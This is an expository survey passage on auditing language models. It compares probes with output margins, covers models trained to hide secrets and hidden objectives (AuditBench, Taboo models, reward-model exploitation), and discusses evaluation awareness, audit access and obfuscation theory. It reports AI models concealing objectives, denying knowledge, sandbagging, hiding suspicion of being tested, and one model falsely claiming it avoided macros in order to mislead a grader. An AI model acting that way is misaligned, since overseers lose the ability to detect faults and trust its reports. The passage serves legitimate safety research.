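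### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues gave language models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

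Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for types of argument not in the probe's training data.

But the model's output probabilities also contained most of this information. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of YES to the probability of NO. Ranking conclusions by this margin required no training and placed valid ones above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The model always answered YES because every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

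Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.2. The model ranks both valid conclusions above both invalid ones, but its greedy answer is YES to all four. If we answer YES only when the margin is above 2.93, all four answers are right. Villuri and colleagues fitted this threshold on other types of argument, and it raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

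Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, mostly preserved the ranking, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

Someone with only query access could estimate the margins by counting sampled answers. A margin of 2.93 means about one NO for every 19 YES answers.

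The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models:

| Model | Accuracy when choosing the likelier of YES and NO | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

When the 8B model could write freely, its accuracy was only 84.8%, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this failure to follow instructions.

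### From hidden state to margin to answer

Villuri and colleagues explain these results with a general argument about information. The model computes the margin as a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the activations in its last layer (the final hidden state), then answers YES if the margin is positive and NO otherwise. Any prediction based on the answer can therefore also be made from the margin, and any prediction based on the margin can be made from the hidden state. So the best possible prediction of validity cannot improve from the hidden state to the margin, or from the margin to the answer.

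The argument applies to the best possible prediction, so it does not guarantee that a linear probe on a middle layer will beat the margin. By the same reasoning, the prompt contains at least as much information as the hidden state computed from it, and a good logician could judge the conclusion without any model. Computation can still make that information easier to use. In the 0.6B model, a linear probe did little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 0.964 by layer 18, because the network had already done much of the computation needed to judge the conclusion.

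It also matters how much of the output an investigator sees. The margin compares only two tokens, but Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 in its vocabulary. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the final hidden state, so there are far more equations than unknowns. An investigator who has every token's probability at full precision can normally reproduce any linear probe on that state by fitting a linear formula to the log-probabilities. Such a formula is an external scorer under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, so strictly speaking, a linear probe can demonstrate hidden knowledge only if it reads an earlier layer. Commercial services usually return probabilities for just a few tokens, so the final state may still contain information that their users can't get from the output.

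Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model's answers may be no better than chance. If the model's margin ranks the cases well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold will fix it. If the margin ranks them poorly but a probe ranks them well, the information is concealed, and an investigator needs the activations to find it. If both rank them poorly, the information is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can find.

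One test of the method used a maze task in which the wording of a candidate answer could not reveal whether it was correct. The prompt lists an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. Each wrong position is the correct end of another path, so a probe that saw only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. With four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin reached an AUC of 0.538 and the method's probe reached 0.581. These low scores support the method, since the probe did not find knowledge where the model had practically none.

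With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage was larger here than on any of the logic tests in the table. The margin was too weak for any threshold to help much, so most of this advantage looks like concealment, on a task the model could only partly solve.

### Does the criticism apply to factual recall?

A shifted threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order, and therefore K, unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also included the comparison that Villuri and colleagues recommend. P(True) is computed from the letters A and B alone and rises with the margin between them, so ranking candidates by P(True) or by the margin gives the same order. After this comparison, gaps of 14% to 57% remained.

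The 8B model's small advantage of 0.008 does not carry over to the recall experiment either. That model judged 94% of the conclusions correctly, so little information could have been missing from its outputs. The models in the recall experiment answered only about a fifth of their questions correctly. Their results are probably more comparable to those from the short mazes, where a model had some of the information but its outputs barely reflected it.

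Other results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on three standard question sets, P(True) from Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a method that used hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the hidden-state method reached 0.93. Internal methods may also have an advantage when a model deliberately conceals the truth. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested one model instructed to deceive. When the model gave false answers confidently, detection from output probabilities became much less accurate, while detection from activations hardly changed.

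The external scorers in *Inside-Out* may have been weaker than necessary. P(True) relied on the letters A and B, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort a model's scores. With one assignment of letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every valid conclusion below the invalid ones. The effect cannot have been that severe across the recall experiment, because P(True) beat the other external scorers throughout. But words such as YES and NO might have produced a better ranking.

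The probe also had the advantage of training on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scorers used none. One could use the same labels to fit a combination of all three external scores, or of P(True) under several different wordings. Such a combination would still be an external scorer, and the definition requires the probe to beat every external scorer. Gekhman and colleagues tested only three, so their experiment is strong evidence that the probe beats those three and weaker evidence that it beats external scorers in general.

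### What a trained probe contributes

A linear probe that ranks answers correctly might rely partly on what it learned in its own training. It cannot have learned the test facts there, such as the one about Volvo buses, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the training and test sets separate. But it may have learned what right answers generally look like.

When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe of the hidden states did. For the 4B model, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, so a reader could spot them without checking the logic.

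*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among four sampled answers. A probe chose a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector that used only the answer's length and format did so for 35. Most sets included a malformed answer with no readable final result, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. With such answers excluded, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, compared with about 21 expected by chance, but the simple selector did about as well.

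Names of spouses and companies offer fewer such clues than written arguments, but the recall probe's training data could still have contained some. Its right answers were all greedy answers that matched the reference text exactly, while its wrong answers were sampled at high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer names in the reference database's format, which the reference answers added in the test also used. The probe's much higher score for "Volvo Buses" than for "Volvo" fits this explanation, but it could also reflect real knowledge of which part of Volvo makes the bus.

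The format cannot explain all of the probe's results. "BMW" is an ordinary company name and by far the model's most probable answer, yet the probe ranked it fifth of six. The probe also improved the choice among sampled answers when the reference answer had not been added. But the 9% figure depends entirely on added answers, so it most needs checking. One check would be a classifier given only the candidates' text. Another would be to test the probe on facts that became true after the model's training ended. If the probe still ranked the right answers well, it would have to be using something other than the model's knowledge of those facts.

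*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different language model as the control. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations after a question, whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on the model's own activations had a small advantage for facts, about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC, and no advantage for mathematics.

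These probes were not given a candidate answer, so they measured something different from K. Knowing how hard a question is in general helps predict success, but it cannot help rank several answers to the same question. The small advantage for facts is therefore some evidence of information specific to each model, and the lack of a larger one does not count strongly against Gekhman and colleagues.

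A probe may detect something real other than whether an answer is true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated truth from the model's own judgement. Lu collected four models' right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. The important cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted.

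Lu found a direction by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from those of right ones, then tested it on the other subject. When a right answer the model had rejected was compared with a wrong answer it had accepted, the direction ranked the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of comparisons, for all four models and both subjects. The direction therefore followed the model's judgement rather than the truth, although Lu had used only correctness labels to find it.

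P(True) essentially involves asking the model for that judgement, so a probe of this kind may mostly duplicate an external scorer. It could still do better than P(True) if the activations contain a less noisy version of the same judgement. Lu's test also covers only cases selected because the truth and a confident judgement disagree, so it provides little evidence about how often they do. Lu tested transfer between subjects as well as within them, while Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four types of question.

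Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest one reason a probe might miss errors. They found that when a model gives a wrong answer because its training data strongly associated that answer with the question, the internal process resembles recalling a true fact. Activations would then show that the model had retrieved something, but not whether it was true. "BMW" looks like an answer of this type, since the engine really is called the B58. The probe still ranked it low, which suggests that probes can sometimes detect such errors.

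### Reaching the same facts by asking

Gekhman and colleagues used one prompt for each question and gave the models no room to reason, but an investigator with query access can use several prompts and let the model reason. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only prompts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text just before it in the article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

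GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. The text preceding a fact can give clues to it as well as help the model recall it, so their test may overstate what a model has stored, but the test requires no access to weights. Reasoning also closed the gap in the logic test, raising the 0.6B model's accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

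When a language model fails to recall a fact, it often goes wrong at the first token of the answer. If it gives the right first token a probability of one in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of a thousand samples will start with that token, even if the rest of the answer would follow with near certainty. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the right first token and let 16 open models continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Supplying random first tokens lowered accuracy.

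The right first token also gives away part of the answer, so a model given that token might simply guess the rest. To account for this, Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones that were equally probable beforehand and belonged to the same type of answer. The models continued the right beginnings with more confidence, a difference that can be detected from output probabilities without access to activations. But searching over possible first characters without using the right answer gained little, because the models still preferred their own wrong beginnings.

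The probe in *Inside-Out* has the same limitation, since it can score candidate answers but cannot generate them. To identify a bus manufacturer, an investigator could use the probe to score a list of companies. A list of someone's possible spouses might contain billions of names, and even a very accurate probe would rank some wrong ones above the right one.

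## Language models trained to keep a secret, audited with and without internals

Nobody deliberately put the facts about buses and spouses into the models in the previous section, so researchers had to infer what each model knew. A more controlled test is to train a model to use a particular fact while denying it, then have an auditor look for the fact. The researchers know the answer, so they can score the auditor's guesses and compare auditors with different kinds of access.

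### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes three families of models trained to keep a secret. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data, so they have to infer it from the hints in 300 example conversations. The User Gender models give advice that suits a woman, or advice that suits a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. They learned this from 500 examples.

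Each prompt to a model in the third family contains an ordinary question and a secret instruction in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. The model follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but does not reveal what the instruction is.

Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets. When they asked a Taboo model for hints about any word, for instance, it usually gave hints about its secret word. All three families did about as well on such tests as the original models with the secret written into the prompt.

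The auditor was another, smaller language model. It was given one exchange and the type of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction.

Some auditors also received information from the model's activations. The logit lens applies to a middle layer the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. This shows which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

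Many features are active almost everywhere, so Cywiński and colleagues multiplied each feature's average activation by log(1/f), where f is the share of tokens on which it is active in ordinary text. A feature that averages 2 and is active on 1% of tokens scores 9.2, while one that averages 5 and is active on half of all tokens scores 3.5.

On ordinary questions, this information made the auditor more successful in most settings. The same information from the original model, which had no secret, generally did not help, except with the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

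### Why a refusal may contain no secret

Cywiński and colleagues also asked the models directly for their secrets, and the models mostly refused. Auditors still identified the gender and the encoded instruction more often with white-box tools than with the transcript alone. But they did better without internals when they could write the first words of the model's reply and let the model complete it, succeeding more than 90% of the time in both settings. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked very well, perhaps because it had been trained to keep the secret mostly in its own replies.

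Almost no technique uncovered the Taboo models' secret. Cywiński and colleagues explain that training had strongly suppressed the one English token that would reveal it. Combining several techniques helped noticeably.

White-box tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse without using its secret. It only needs to recognise that it should not answer the question. The secret is still in the weights, but it may be absent from the activations during the refusal. If the auditor supplies an opening that calls for the secret, the model has to compute the secret to predict the next token.

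Reading activations therefore also depends on asking the right question. An auditor with the weights can combine the two methods by writing the opening and reading the activations that follow it.

### Traces of narrow training

In an earlier draft of the study, white-box tools worked much better on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues later found that this success was unrealistic because they had trained the models on little besides the secret, which biased the activations towards it. They retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in, and the results above come from these new models.

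Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this bias in 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference still pointed to its subject. In one test, they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The model wrote about a method of baking cakes.

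They then gave these results to an agent, a language model that could plan and run its own investigation. With five queries, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 queries but no access to internals did so for 39%. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

This is a large advantage for white-box access, but it depends on how researchers train their test models. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on small models trained on false facts, mixing the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text. No agent's average grade rose above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means identifying the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method also requires the original model for comparison.

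### An audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep a more complicated secret. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its replies. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 errors shared by all reward models. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

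Four teams that did not know the objective then audited the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to its training data. It cites experiments in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the incriminating documents, which would not have been possible with white-box access but no training data.

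### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Tests on a single model with a single secret may favour one auditing method by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating replies that revealed nothing or by a method that also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

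The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the audited model's internals either. Having the model complete passages of plain text raised the rate to 58.0%, having it write the user's messages to 53.2%, and having it complete chosen openings to 51.6%. In these versions, another language model generated a large variety of inputs. The same techniques added nothing when the agent had to write the inputs itself. Much of the gain therefore came from a more thorough search.

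White-box tools helped with only some of the models. On models trained with documents and the milder method against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stricter method, they lowered it by three to four points. The agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3% with a tool that changed the activations to make the model more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

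The results also differed by behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 by having the model complete chosen openings. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the models had to write users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

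These figures measure the tool and the agent together. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A better investigator might have learned more from the same activations. The advantage of the other tools varied with how the model was trained. Having the model complete plain text worked best on models trained on documents, which are also plain text. On the models trained on conversations and more strictly trained not to confess, no tool beat conversation alone by more than about two points.

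In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### What a tool adds to asking

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. To remove it, they trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten pieces of information. For example, a rule might be to say yes only if oversight is low and risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict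 others.

When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When their explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools worked best, raising accuracy by three to five percentage points. These tools estimate how much each piece of information affects the model's decision. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, because they mostly reflected what was in the input, whether or not the model used it.

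Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve an auditor's accuracy. Let I be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the transcript, the explanation and the new input. Even an auditor who makes the best possible use of everything available gains at most √(I/2) in accuracy, where I is in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is zero, the tool cannot help. But the bound allows a gain of five percentage points when I is only 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit.

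The restriction to ten decisions is essential because an auditor with unlimited queries could ask the model for each new decision, or change one piece of information at a time until the rule became clear. In this experiment, gradients reduce the number of queries an auditor needs but reveal nothing that more queries could not.

Results on models with planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. For example, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short function called randomNum(max, min) returns. After the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 did.

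They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It did just as well with the transcript alone as with any of three tools that read activations. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One of the tools described activations in words. When that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the tool's descriptions explicitly stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

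### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, where researchers insert the activations, followed by a question in plain English. They train the oracle on activations whose source text is known, so they can check its answers.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations without requiring an auditor to ask questions. Each consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor receives only z and computes a vector R(z). Training minimizes the average of |h − R(z)|², so good descriptions should contain whatever distinguishes one activation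 from another.

The autoencoders in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, an autoencoder's squared error is 30% of the error from always predicting the average activation.

This training does not reward true statements, and the descriptions contain many false ones. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens.

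A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

These tools have had some success with Taboo models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four original models to twelve Taboo versions of them. The descriptions included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Even at the lower rate, 20 descriptions would have a 95% chance of including the word at least once if positions were independent. An auditor would still have to pick it out from the other words.

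In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most models. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that oracles identify the word more accurately when they score a list of candidates than when they answer freely. Oracles, like the probes for factual knowledge, work best when someone can supply the possible answers.

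Such descriptions may reveal something that the model cannot report itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question.

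Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader could find the information there without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Better autoencoders and longer training brought no lasting improvement on this task, which fits the negative result of Karvonen and colleagues.

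The most favourable result concerns the model with the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a new auditing agent a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data. For example, the agent would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then find this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models. The invented Oxford study appeared in some descriptions, although it was not in the texts used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained this knowledge.

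Agents with this tool identified the objective more often than agents without it, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data did not reliably help. Here, access to the weights partly made up for not having the training data. But the auditor had to choose the right layer, because descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they found the Oxford study almost immediately and gained nothing from the autoencoder.

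### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers can look for remarks about testing in its replies, but it might recognise a test without mentioning it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for such cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

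These percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. If one description in 1,000 were flagged by mistake, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss clear cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in its written replies, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

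Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make that suspicion more or less likely. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic tended to lower the model's measured awareness of being tested. Shifting its activations towards a known direction for being tested raised the measure, and shifting them away lowered it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is critical of the method, accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but is less certain that "suspicion" is the right word for it.

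An auditor without the weights could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in the UK institute's testing, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If it identified them when asked, questioning a model can show that it can recognise tests. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question may prompt the model to work this out for the first time, and that a deceptive model could lie. Activations recorded during the test are better evidence of what the model represented then.

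Internals may also suggest why a model took an action visible in the transcript. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not, which anyone reading the program could see was false. Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

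### What access auditors need

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, look for the cause of a failure in the model's activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.

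The experiments on planted secrets give only limited support to the part of this argument about interpreting activations, and they hardly test the rest. None of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* used gradients to search for inputs or fine-tuned the model, although in *Pando* gradients were the only kind of internal information that reliably helped.

The successful black-box methods also require more than an ordinary chat service offers, because they involve writing the beginning of the model's reply or having it continue plain text outside a conversation. Someone with the weights can do both, as often as they like and without the developer seeing which tests they run. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask for the weights even if the best methods turned out to need only queries.

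The main argument against giving auditors the weights is that anyone who holds a copy could leak them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. It also notes that black-box audits avoid some of the risks of deeper access and that their results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice.

Casper and colleagues propose a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model, including fine-tuning, but cannot copy its weights. They also want auditors to see documentation and training data, which they call outside-the-box access. In the audits of the model with the hidden objective, agents that searched only the pretraining documents did well without using the activations. But training data may not reveal everything, since nothing in the Taboo models' training data stated their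 secret word.

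## Obfuscation and undetectable backdoors: when the weights reveal nothing more

Ordinary fine-tuning trained the models in the previous section to withhold secrets, but nobody designed their weights to withstand inspection. Cryptographers have studied how to design programs that do. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same while its code reveals as little as possible. A neural network is also a program, so results about obfuscation apply to what white-box access can reveal. Some secrets can be recovered from any version of a program's code, but others can be hidden so that no feasible inspection finds them.

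### A secret that any version of the code gives away

Perfect obfuscation would ensure that someone with a program's code could learn nothing more from it than they could by running the program on inputs they choose. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001) that no method achieves this for all programs.

Someone who has a program's code can always copy it and pass it on. Barak and colleagues therefore use a much weaker requirement for obfuscation, under which someone with the code must not be able to answer any yes-or-no question about the program noticeably better than someone with query access. Even this weaker form of obfuscation is impossible in general.

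The proof uses two programs, the vault and the checker, that share two secret random strings, α and β, of k bits each. The vault returns β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise. The checker takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. With α = 4711 and β = 9020, for example, the vault returns 9020 for 4711 and zeros for every other input, and the checker tests whether a given program returns 9020 for 4711.

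Suppose an investigator receives the checker and an unknown program, which is either the vault or a dummy that always returns zeros. An investigator who has the code of both can run the checker on the unknown program without understanding how either works. The checker returns 1 for the vault and 0 for the dummy, except in the unlikely case that β is all zeros. Disguising the vault's code doesn't prevent this, because every correct version of the vault returns β on α, and the checker tests only for that output.

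Someone with query access can send inputs to the unknown program and send programs of their own to the checker. An input reveals something only if it is α, and a program sent to the checker reveals something only if it returns β on α. Each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 128, the chance that any of a billion guesses of each kind succeeds is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. The only useful step would be to give the unknown program itself to the checker, which is impossible for someone who has only the program's answers.

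Barak and colleagues combine the vault and the checker into a single program that nobody can obfuscate. A switch added to the input selects which of the two runs. Anyone who has the code can fix the switch each way to recover both programs, then give the vault's code to the checker as input.

If the programs are circuits, whose inputs have a fixed length, the obfuscated vault may be too long for the checker to take as input. A modified checker avoids this problem by providing α in encrypted form, performing single logic operations on encrypted bits, and revealing α to anyone who returns an encryption of β. Someone with the vault's code can then work through its gates one at a time on the encrypted α, but someone with only query access has no gates to work through. This version needs one-way functions, but an efficient obfuscator would itself provide them, so efficient perfect obfuscation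 is impossible whether or not one-way functions exist.

If one-way functions exist, then for some programs, anyone who has a program that computes the same function can reconstruct the entire original source code, but a chosen bit of that source looks random to someone who can only make queries. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but anyone can extract the secret key from any program that encrypts with it.

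Barak and colleagues acknowledge that these programs are contrived, and many other programs contain nothing that queries can't reveal. If someone can reconstruct a program exactly from queries, the reconstruction is already a perfect obfuscation, because it contains only what queries reveal.

### Programs that only produce samples

The vault and the checker respond to inputs, so the proof compares white-box access with query access, while Song asked how white-box access compares with samples. Barak and colleagues also considered that case, and their answer depends on what the holder of the code is trying to do.

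If one-way functions exist, perfect obfuscation of samplers is impossible when the holder of the code may produce any output at all. One example is a program that outputs random messages, each with a tag computed from a secret key, where nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message. The holder of the code can hand over a working source of new tagged messages, the program itself, but someone with only samples would have to forge tags to do the same. Kearns and colleagues' example of random strings paired with a hidden function shows much the same thing.

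Barak and colleagues could not determine whether perfect obfuscation is possible when the holder only has to answer a yes-or-no question. Gaussian pancakes do not show that it is impossible. Song's test uses score estimates to detect whether there is a secret direction, which no efficient test on samples can do, but a program that samples the pancakes without ever computing a score might not reveal the answer.

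Language models take prompts, so they are more like the vault and the checker. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input is a special case of a randomized program, so the impossibility result also covers programs that generate randomized replies to prompts.

### Hiding everything except the behaviour

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

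*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) illustrates this with the polynomial (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶, which expands to 32x¹⁵y + 1120x¹³y³ and six more terms. Someone who always published the expanded form would hide which of the two formulas they had started with. For polynomials in many variables, though, that form can be too long to write down. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a substitute that runs in polynomial time. Its output may differ between the two formulas, but no efficient test can tell which one it came from.

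This guarantee does not directly promise to hide any particular secret, but Barak and colleagues showed that such an obfuscator hides a secret about as well as any other method could. Suppose P is our program and P′ is an equivalent version that keeps some secret safe. We pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as P′, then obfuscate it. The result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated P′, so anyone who could extract the secret from the obfuscated P could also extract it from the obfuscated P′. But anyone who has P′ can run the obfuscator on it, so they could extract the secret from P′ too, which contradicts our assumption that P′ keeps it safe.

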